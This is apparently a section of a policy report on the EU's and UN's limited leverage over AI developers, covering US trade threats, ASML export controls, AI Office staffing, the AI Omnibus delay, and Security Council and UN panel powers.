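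The US government has made it riskier for other countries to copy the EU. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, the office that negotiates American trade policy, threatened fees or restrictions on European services. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* reports that the office said it would take a similar approach to other countries pursuing "an EU-style strategy". A country that exports cars to the United States now has to weigh the benefits of a European-style AI law against the risk to those exports.

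The EU could create its own incentives. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests making access to European data or manufacturing conditional on signing the code of practice. This might work with middle powers that have no frontier developers, but the most important developers are in countries that have more to offer the EU in return, or to withhold from it.

### ASML and the export licences

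According to ECFR, ASML has 79% of the world market for lithography, the process chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML is also the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which manufacturers of the leading AI chips depend on. These machines use light with a much shorter wavelength than older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they can print finer patterns and fit more computing power onto a chip.

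ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Netherlands has limited exports of some DUV machines since 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ECFR argues that these limits have slowed Chinese AI. The telecoms company Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have struggled to increase production of chips at seven nanometres or below (an industry label for a generation of chips, not an exact measurement).

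Despite the limits, SMIC produced a seven-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in 2023 without ASML's most advanced equipment, according to Calcara (2026) in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that limiting sales will make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. Limiting sales therefore gains time but may weaken this leverage later.

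The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides what ASML may export. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, sets common rules and lists the goods that need a licence. National authorities grant or refuse the licences, and a government can add items to the list for its own exporters, as the Netherlands did in 2023.

The United States has influenced European decisions on exporting chipmaking equipment more than the EU has. Calcara describes how the US pressed the Netherlands to stop exports of high-end chipmaking machines to China, despite opposition from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. The US later tried to get European governments to restrict components too, which would have affected the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

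The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further. Allies would have 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. ASML would lose more of its DUV machine sales in China and much of its business servicing machines already there.

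China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, according to Stanciuc, while Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, puts the share at around a fifth. Losing even a fifth of its revenue would be serious for ASML. Reiners adds that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, and that China might retaliate against the Netherlands to discourage others from siding with Washington.

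On 30 November EU trade ministers discussed the bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), and several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, who joined by video. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also insisted that Europe's controls were effective, with "no leakage", as Euronews reported in *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

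In this dispute, the EU gave the Netherlands political support. That may help the Dutch resist, but it gives the Commission no power to use ASML's exports for its own aims, such as persuading China to join an agreement on AI safety. European governments might not agree on such an aim anyway. Reiners argues that they don't share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI and that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with American ones.

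### A simulated trade war with China

A tabletop exercise in 2026 tested what might happen if the Commission tried to use ASML against China. *If Brussels starts a trade war, Beijing will finish it* (2026), a Financial Times column republished by the Irish Times, is an attendee's account of the exercise. The players, mostly academics and think-tank staff, represented the Commission, the Council, several EU governments and China, with smaller roles for countries such as the United States and Japan.

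The Commission's players wanted to threaten steep tariffs and use the EU's anti-coercion instrument to exploit China's need for ASML's machines. The German and Spanish players urged caution. The Dutch players at first seemed willing to restrict ASML's sales further, but then worried about damaging their country's most valuable technology company.

Even a weaker version of the plan led the Chinese player to threaten to cut off rare earths, metals that European factories need for motors and electronics, and to point out that Europe's drug industry depends on Chinese raw materials. The EU eventually accepted China's vague offer to provide a small economic stimulus and, in two months, present plans to reduce its excess industrial capacity. The Chinese player said afterwards that nothing the EU did had felt like a serious threat, and expected to be able to stall again after the two months.

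Timing was part of the problem, because losing access to lithography machines might have a limited effect on China after a few months, whereas a lack of rare earths could severely disrupt European car production within weeks. Stockpiling rare earths is difficult because China requires licences that name the final user, so it can refuse to supply a buyer that seems to be building up reserves.

ASML's supply chain is vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* reports that a German coatings firm faced a shutdown without Chinese rare earths. If China cut off such suppliers, it could reduce ASML's output for every customer, including the manufacturers of American AI chips.

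The exercise was a single game described by one participant, so it can't show how often the game would end this way. The EU players also sought a consensus when they might not have needed one, since Germany, Spain and the Netherlands have about a third of the EU's population, slightly too little to block a qualified majority by themselves. Still, the Dutch change of mind seems realistic, because the Netherlands would bear most of the cost of restricting ASML while all 27 countries would share the benefit.

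### Europe's dependence on American AI

The EU has much less leverage over the United States than ASML's market share suggests, because it depends heavily on American companies. ECFR estimates from 2025 figures that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The EU's planned €20 billion "AI gigafactories" and France's planned data centres would together probably provide only around 2% of the world's compute. Even Mistral relies on American chips. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers only 15%.

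In January 2025 the Biden administration showed how Washington could use this dependence. Its "AI diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. Seventeen of the 27 EU member states faced limits, including Poland and the Baltic states, which Calcara describes as vigorous supporters of American security policy. EU leaders feared that the rule would divide the single market, since a company might be able to build a data centre in Germany but not in Poland. The EU's response was muted, according to ECFR. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, arguing mainly that it harmed American industry.

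The June 2026 order to Anthropic had a more immediate effect, because companies keep the chips they have bought but can lose access to an online model overnight. President Macron called for more cooperation across borders, while several members of the European Parliament took the order as proof that Europe needed its own technology. APCO, a consultancy, warns that restrictive sovereignty rules could raise costs and reduce access to innovation. Both cooperation and European technology would take years to make much difference, so for now a European company that depends on an American model has to accept the risk of losing it or pay to keep a less capable one ready.

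The United States can also deal with European governments one at a time. Calcara reports that Sweden and Greece have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, while the EU as a whole isn't taking part. The United States has also tried to recruit the Netherlands, which hesitated to join a project that bypasses the EU.

### American trade threats against EU digital rules

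Washington can use tariffs to punish European exporters for the Commission's decisions about American technology companies. *US Coercion and EU Responses* (Schild, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered to deal with steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU took a more "balanced approach" to digital rules. The following month, the US Trade Representative threatened European services and named companies including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

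In May 2026 the EU finalised a trade deal that caps American tariffs on most of its exports at 15%. But on 26 June Trump made another threat, promising a 100% tariff on goods from any country that taxed American digital services and saying that this would override existing trade deals (Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*).

The EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July. The next day Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and claimed that the EU would have to reverse its fines on American companies (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The legal basis would be Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president penalise countries for unfair trade practices. The threat was credible because the White House had used the same law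 a day earlier to announce tariffs on more than 60 countries.

The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra 10% tariff on all of it would come to €53 billion a year if trade didn't fall, about 60 times the Google fine. American importers would pay part of this, but European carmakers and chemical companies would lose sales and have good reason to lobby their governments against the next fine, even if they had no interest in Google or AI.

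The effect of the threats is less clear. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the US and the EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". The American think tank ITIF quotes him in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) and urges Washington to prepare an investigation in case the talks fail. ECFR claims that Trump's threats over chip exports had already made the EU weaken its digital rules.

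But the EU also had domestic reasons to relax its rules. In July 2025, European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. The Commission still fined Google despite months of warnings. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, nine days after Trump's announcement, and it sent its first requests for information in August. A large fine on an American AI developer would be a better test of whether the threats work, because little is at stake for anyone in a request for information.

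### What the anti-coercion instrument could do

The EU adopted the anti-coercion instrument in 2023. According to GMF's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, the idea arose during Trump's first term, after American steel tariffs and threats of sanctions over a gas pipeline. The immediate cause was China's informal trade retaliation against Lithuania in 2021, in a dispute over Taiwan.

The law defines coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. Trump's post of 24 July seems to fit, since it threatened a tariff and demanded the reversal of fines. The EU would respond in several steps:

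1. The Commission examines the measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this by qualified majority, as Crowell & Moring's *The Anti-Coercion Instrument* explains. The Council normally has eight weeks.
3. The EU tries to persuade the other country to stop.
4. If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, unless enough member states oppose them.

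The possible countermeasures include tariffs, export controls, limits on investment and intellectual property, and blocking access to the single market, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. The EU could also exclude American companies from public contracts or stop royalty payments to them, as The Irish Times noted in *EU stands its ground on digital rules despite Trump warning* (2025). The instrument therefore suits the United States better than tariffs alone, because American technology companies mainly sell Europe services and licences.

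The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It considered doing so in early 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with 10% tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat. An analyst at the Elcano Institute, a Spanish think tank, quoted by DW, thought it would be inconsistent to go from no response to an untried political weapon. An analyst at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, saw the instrument as a way to fine-tune the response. The first two steps in using it could take six months, far longer than a president needs to announce a tariff, so it may be more useful as a threat prepared in advance than as a quick reply.

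The choice of target matters as much as the decision to retaliate. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* that the EU could use the instrument to stop ASML's exports. This would give the EU a say over lithography exports, which it lacks under the ordinary licensing system. But most American AI chips are made in Taiwanese factories that already have ASML's machines, so a ban on sales to the United States would delay new American factories long before it affected OpenAI or Google.

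Blocking American AI models would hurt their developers sooner than excluding them from public contracts, but it would also cut European companies off from the models they use, as Washington's order did in June 2026. Public contracts are a more practical target. The EU could start by excluding American companies from contracts for services that European suppliers also offer, and let hospitals and businesses keep using the models they can't yet replace.

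## What limits the EU from within?

Even without American tariff threats, the EU could use only part of the leverage its market gives it. The treaties leave military and security matters to national governments, some decisions need the agreement of all 27 member states, and the office that supervises frontier AI is small. Many European politicians also fear that strict enforcement would hurt Europe's own AI companies.

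### Powers that stay with the member states

The Treaty on European Union limits the EU to the powers its members have given it, and Article 4(2) makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state.

The EU's treaties don't mention AI. Lawmakers based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them harmonise national laws to make the single market work better. They used the same article for the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

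Article 114 suits rules about selling AI models, but it has limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on almost all tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between member states. An EU law banning companies from training very dangerous models could face a similar objection. Its defenders would have to show that different national bans would otherwise split the market.

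The AI Act excludes AI systems used purely for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies this by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and arguing that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports that a coalition of member states led by France was the main force behind such exemptions.

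Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to an ambulance service, which uses it to rank emergency calls by urgency, and to an army, which uses it to select drone targets. Because the model is on the civilian market, its developer has all the usual duties, such as testing it for systemic risks. The ambulance service's system counts as high-risk, so from December 2027 it must also meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight. The Act sets no requirements for the army's system, although its mistakes could also kill people.

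If the Commission had the model recalled because it was too easy to manipulate, the ambulance service would have to replace it. The army could probably keep it, since under Recital 24 the Act shouldn't stop security bodies from using AI for their own purposes. If the company trained a separate version only for armies, the Commission would have no clear right even to ask how the company had tested it. If the ambulance service later borrowed the military version, the Act would start to apply, and the service itself would have to make sure that the model complied.

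The AI Act's national-security exclusion may be wider than EU law allows. In a 2020 case about French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store customers' data, the Court of Justice held that the national-security exception in EU law covers only what governments do themselves, not what they require of companies. The AI Act's exclusion applies no matter who carries out the activity. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this conflicts with the Court's case law, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

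The same article warns that governments might label border control as national security to avoid the Act. The Act does cover public security, but public and national security are hard to distinguish, since terrorism can fall under either. However, security agencies often depend on commercial developers, which might not find it profitable to build a separate product just to escape the Act.

In an AI race, the most important gap in the EU's authority concerns frontier models that a government builds or buys only for its own security. The Commission couldn't inspect such a model even if it ran in a data centre in Paris. If the United States and China invited Europe into an agreement on military AI, each European government, not the EU, would have to decide whether to open its programme to inspectors.

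### How few states can block a decision?

Amending the AI Act takes a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the Parliament. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 member states must vote in favour, so any 13 can block a proposal by opposing it or abstaining. Even the 13 smallest can do this, though together they have only about 10% of the EU's population.

States with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a proposal in the Council, but the treaty requires at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% and still need a fourth country, though it could be one as small as Malta.

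Other decisions need unanimity, so one government can usually block them by voting against, though not by abstaining. In May 2022, for example, Hungary held up an EU embargo on Russian oil until it won an exemption for pipeline oil. A government that depended on Chinese investment or American weapons could likewise hold up sanctions over AI.

| Decision | Who must agree | Fewest states that can block it |
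|---|---|---|
| Fine an AI developer or order it to withdraw a model | The Commission | States have no vote |
| Amend the AI Act | A qualified majority in the Council, and the Parliament | Four, with over 35% of the population |
| Join a treaty on the safety of AI products | A qualified majority in the Council, and the Parliament | Four, with over 35% of the population |
| Impose sanctions on a country that breaks an AI treaty | All governments | One |
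| Set the EU's seven-year budget | All governments, and the Parliament | One |
| Change the EU treaties to cover military AI | All governments, then ratification in every country | One |

Voting rules are hardly an obstacle to enforcing the AI Act against a developer. Governments can lobby the Commission or try to weaken the law, but France couldn't veto a fine on Mistral. Voting rules are a much greater obstacle to an EU foreign policy on AI.

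### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office's safety unit seems to have grown little since it gained its new powers. In June, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The lower figure probably comes from a narrower count, not from departures. In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

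The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than Britain's AI Security Institute but had a smaller budget. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute can test models but, unlike the Office, can't fine a company or take a model off the market. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

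The British institute also recruited faster than the AI Office. In its first three months it hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier AI companies. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* pointed out that after more than 100 days, the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed an adviser, but it still has to compete for specialists with companies that employ thousands of people and pay far more than a public administration. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay.

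If a thorough evaluation of a frontier model took six people three months, half of the unit's 36 people could complete 12 a year by working on nothing else. Six developers releasing three models each in a year would require 18. The Office can hire outside experts to test models, and it can shift much of the work to developers by demanding their own test results. But it needs enough specialists to notice when those results are misleading.

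Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have sent the Commission a letter asking it to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary on the letter, predicts that until then the Office will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Relying on complaints would work badly for the most serious risks, because an outsider can complain about a missing copyright summary but will rarely know that a company skipped a safety test.

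The AI Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but "without prejudice" to the EU's next seven-year budget, so it doesn't guarantee any money. It also adds to the Office's work, which now includes supervising AI products whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can carry out on-site inspections, and when a national authority asks it to act against one of these products, it has four months to say whether it will. In November 2025, when the Commission proposed this centralisation, the Office planned to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. If these recruits mainly supervise chatbots and search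 engines, the frontier-model team may remain about as small as before.

### Late national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. If a bank's AI system unfairly refuses loans, for example, the case would normally go to a national authority, not the AI Office. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be its single contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

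The Commission can still supervise frontier models without the missing authorities, but the rest of the Act is enforced unevenly. A company might face an experienced regulator in one country and none in another. The EU's own advisory bodies were late too. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) records that 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office in April 2026 when it would set up the Advisory Forum, the only formal channel for civil society under the Act. The Forum held its second meeting in November, according to Uuk.

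### The AI Omnibus

These delays gave the Commission an argument for postponing the high-risk rules. It proposed the change on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules would have started to apply.

| High-risk AI | Examples | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
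| Stand-alone systems | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products | Medical devices, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some products will be exempt for longer than the postponement itself. If a company sells even one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can usually keep selling that type without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company with a new hiring tool would have good reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028. This loophole should shrink over time, because few AI products go years without a major update.

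The Omnibus also weakened some other duties. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough about it. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements in the EU's machinery law instead of most of the AI Act. But the Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

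The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards weren't ready and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The first reason is fair, because without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool can't be sure how to prove that the tool is accurate enough. The second reflects less well on the member states, because many governments that had missed their own deadline then helped postpone the rules their authorities were supposed to enforce.

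The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause in June 2025, a month before Airbus and other European companies requested a two-year delay. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had already argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that inconsistent and restrictive regulation was holding back the European economy.

In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider plans to simplify digital law, which they saw as a historic rollback of people's rights. Because of the delay, if an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job in early 2027, the Act's requirements for such systems won't yet apply, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still will.

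The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes more division than the totals show. The right-wing group Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise, and most French liberals and socialists abstained.

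### Do strict rules weaken European AI firms?

Europe is behind in AI development and investment. Csernatoni, citing Draghi's report, notes that 73% of foundation models since 2017 have come from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States.

The AI Act can't have caused most of this gap, because it entered into force only in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules of 2018, might have contributed. Investors may also have anticipated the Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021. Csernatoni accepts that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters some founders and investors. But she considers fragmented markets, cautious investors and dependence on foreign cloud companies much larger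 obstacles.

EU pension funds invest far less in venture capital than American funds do. According to CFG's *AI Preparedness*, EU pension assets equal about 32% of GDP, compared with 142% in the United States, and EU funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% for American funds. If these percentages cover the same funds, pension money in venture capital equals less than 0.01% of GDP in the EU and about 2.7% in the United States. CFG also reports that about 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth over $1 billion, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly before a draft of the AI Act was public.

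Comparisons with other countries support the same conclusion. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023 and still has the strongest frontier developers outside the United States. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its best-known AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Both comparisons are imperfect, since China's government also supports its companies heavily and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's.

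The burden also falls on different companies depending on the rule. The strictest duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, because Mistral is the only EU firm competing at the frontier. The high-risk rules affect many more European businesses, including small makers of medical or recruitment software that can't afford a large legal department. These businesses have a much stronger case for relief than frontier developers do. The Omnibus broadly reflects this, since it postpones the high-risk rules but leaves the Commission's powers over frontier models in place.

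The delay to the high-risk rules makes it possible to test whether regulation is the main obstacle. If it is, investment in European AI for hiring, credit and medicine should grow faster during the delay than investment in AI that the rules never covered. If both grow at the same rate, lack of capital or customers is the more likely explanation.

### Does retreating from the rules cost influence?

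Csernatoni argues that deregulation would weaken Europe's bargaining power in international talks, because the EU would leave technology companies and rival governments to set the agenda. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Act had gone from a model for other countries to a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed it, and the Commission's leaders were still undecided about whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible costs if other countries didn't follow.

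There is little evidence that the retreat has already reduced the EU's influence. South Korea modelled much of its law on the Act, but its parliament passed that law in December 2024, long before the Omnibus, so the law isn't evidence of how governments respond to the delay. The leading AI companies signed the EU's code of practice while European companies were publicly asking for a pause, and most remain signatories. The Omnibus didn't change the rules for frontier models or the size of the market, which give the leading companies their incentive to cooperate.

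The damage to the EU's credibility is easier to see. A company that spent millions preparing for August 2026 did so earlier than necessary, while a competitor that bet on a delay saved money. Companies will remember this as December 2027 approaches. Suppose preparing early costs a firm €1 million and rushing at the last minute costs €1.5 million. If the firm thinks there is a 40% chance of another postponement long enough that it won't need to prepare yet, waiting costs €0.9 million on average, so it will wait. If enough firms do the same, many will be unprepared by the deadline, and that will become an argument for postponing again.

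Weak enforcement could have the same effect on frontier developers. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's AI hacking incidents that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk. Voss is an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to the same centre-right party, so dissatisfaction with enforcement isn't limited to her opponents.

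The two sides of the dispute agree on more than they seem to. CFG argues that Europe's regulatory leverage depends on its economic weight, so a shrinking share of the world economy would eventually weaken the Brussels effect, however strict the rules were. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reported in May 2026 that Parliament's main groups had called for investment in European alternatives to American frontier models. The Commission has combined enforcement with record investment in AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). But data centres take years to build, while the Commission could hire another hundred specialists sooner, for perhaps €20 million a year, about 0.01% of the EU's budget.

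## What can the UN do about AI, and what does its Charter rule out?

Almost every government belongs to the UN, but it has less power over its members than the EU does. Its Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded it, gives it few ways to make them do anything. UN bodies can study AI, bring governments together and recommend rules. Only the Security Council can order every member to act, and the United States and China can each veto the order.

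### What the Charter allows

Article 10 of the Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations on almost any international issue, including AI. In March 2024 it adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese-drafted one on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding on governments. The Assembly's main binding power over members is to divide the UN's costs among them under Article 17.

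The Security Council can go much further, because Article 25 obliges members to carry out its decisions. Before it imposes sanctions, it has to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could presumably also apply it to an AI system that had escaped human control or was helping terrorists to make a virus.

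The Security Council's voting rules are the obstacle. A decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members, so seven can block it by abstaining, and any permanent member can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The United States and China could therefore each use the veto to shield their own AI companies. The other members can't remove the veto on their own, because all five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter.

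The Secretary-General can offer to mediate in a conflict and, under Article 99, can bring anything that may threaten peace to the Security Council's attention. Guterres used Article 99 in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. A letter invoking Article 99 over AI would attract a lot of attention, but the Council could ignore it.

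Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, unless the Security Council is taking enforcement measures. A UN committee couldn't use a General Assembly resolution to demand entry to a data centre in Texas. The US government could still invite inspectors or accept them under a separate treaty.

### Resolution 1540 as a model for AI

In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. On 28 April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which bars every state from helping non-state actors, such as terrorists, get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against this, guard the relevant materials and control their export.

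The Council had usually imposed duties on particular countries during a crisis, but Resolution 1540 was more like a law for the whole world. It had a precedent in Resolution 1373 of 2001, which created the Council's counter-terrorism machinery (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

A committee of the Council's members collects reports on how states carry out Resolution 1540 and helps those that lack expertise. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but implementation has been slow. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, passed a comprehensive export-control law only in 2010, six years after the resolution. The committee can't punish a state for being late. That would take another Council decision, which a permanent member friendly to the state could veto.

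An AI resolution of the same kind might require every state to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing frontier models, make developers protect their models, and report on its new laws within six months. It would have to define which models it covered. A threshold based on training compute would be clear, but it could be out of date within a year or two. Models would also be harder to intercept than centrifuges, which customs officers can look for, because a model is a file that someone can copy in hours.

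Resolution 1540 appealed to the permanent members because it didn't restrict their own arsenals. A resolution against model theft might appeal to them for the same reason, since neither the US nor China wants a terrorist group to have a model that can design pathogens. The drafters would still have to deal with open-weight models, because Chinese companies release many of their best models this way. A ban on letting non-state actors obtain dangerous models could therefore hurt China's industry, and China would probably veto it. A limit on how powerful a model anyone may train would mainly restrain American and Chinese companies, so both governments would have a reason to veto it.

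Some governments objected in 2004 that the Security Council's 15 members were making law for every country, and they would probably object again over AI. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat, which Guterres called a major shortcoming, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). The Council has also struggled with much smaller steps. In September 2026, its members reportedly had tense talks over new wording on technology in a statement about terrorism, even though such statements create no new legal duties.

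### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two new AI institutions rest on the Assembly's weaker powers. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, and UN staff can't be members. Guterres picked the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and most of America's European allies voted in favour.

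The Panel's mandate is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. It could report, for example, that outside testing finds dangers that developers miss, but it couldn't tell governments to require such tests. It also has no right to test a model or question a developer. If a company kept an accident secret, the EU's AI Office could demand the information, but the Panel would have to wait for a leak.

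The Panel published its first output, a preliminary report, during the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions, and stressed the urgent need for guardrails. The paper comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had itself proposed an international panel and is therefore sympathetic to this one.

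In November the Panel followed up with a brief on building AI capacity. According to allAfrica (2026), it recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Such work is useful because a company in California may never notice that its safeguards fail in a language none of its staff speak.

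The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its formal result is a summary by the co-chairs, which no government has to sign. At the July meeting, Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a training network, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative to make AI's environmental impact more transparent. These were the Secretary-General's own initiatives, so they didn't commit the governments that attended.

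| Body | What it can do about AI | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommend rules, create UN bodies, set the UN's budget | Oblige a state to regulate a developer |
| Security Council | Order all members to act against a threat to peace | Act against the veto of a permanent member |
| Secretary-General | Warn the Council, mediate, convene summits | Give orders to states or companies |
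| Scientific Panel | Assess published research | Prescribe policy, study military AI or compel access to models |
| Global Dialogue | Let all countries compare their approaches | Adopt binding rules |

### November 2026: Bridgetown and the Security Council

In the main week of speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres warned that week against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

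On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, attended by more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety institutes and universities. There, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. allAfrica reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't implement these alone. He wanted member states to develop the framework within a year and set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

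The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for several countries to share, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Call to Action creates no legal duties.

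Guterres's request leaves open the hardest questions: who would do the independent evaluation and how they would get access to the models. The Panel can't do it under its present mandate. The Assembly could widen that mandate by a simple vote, but the evaluators would still need either the developers' consent or a national law requiring developers to give them access. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the framework would depend on those two governments far more than on the other 191.

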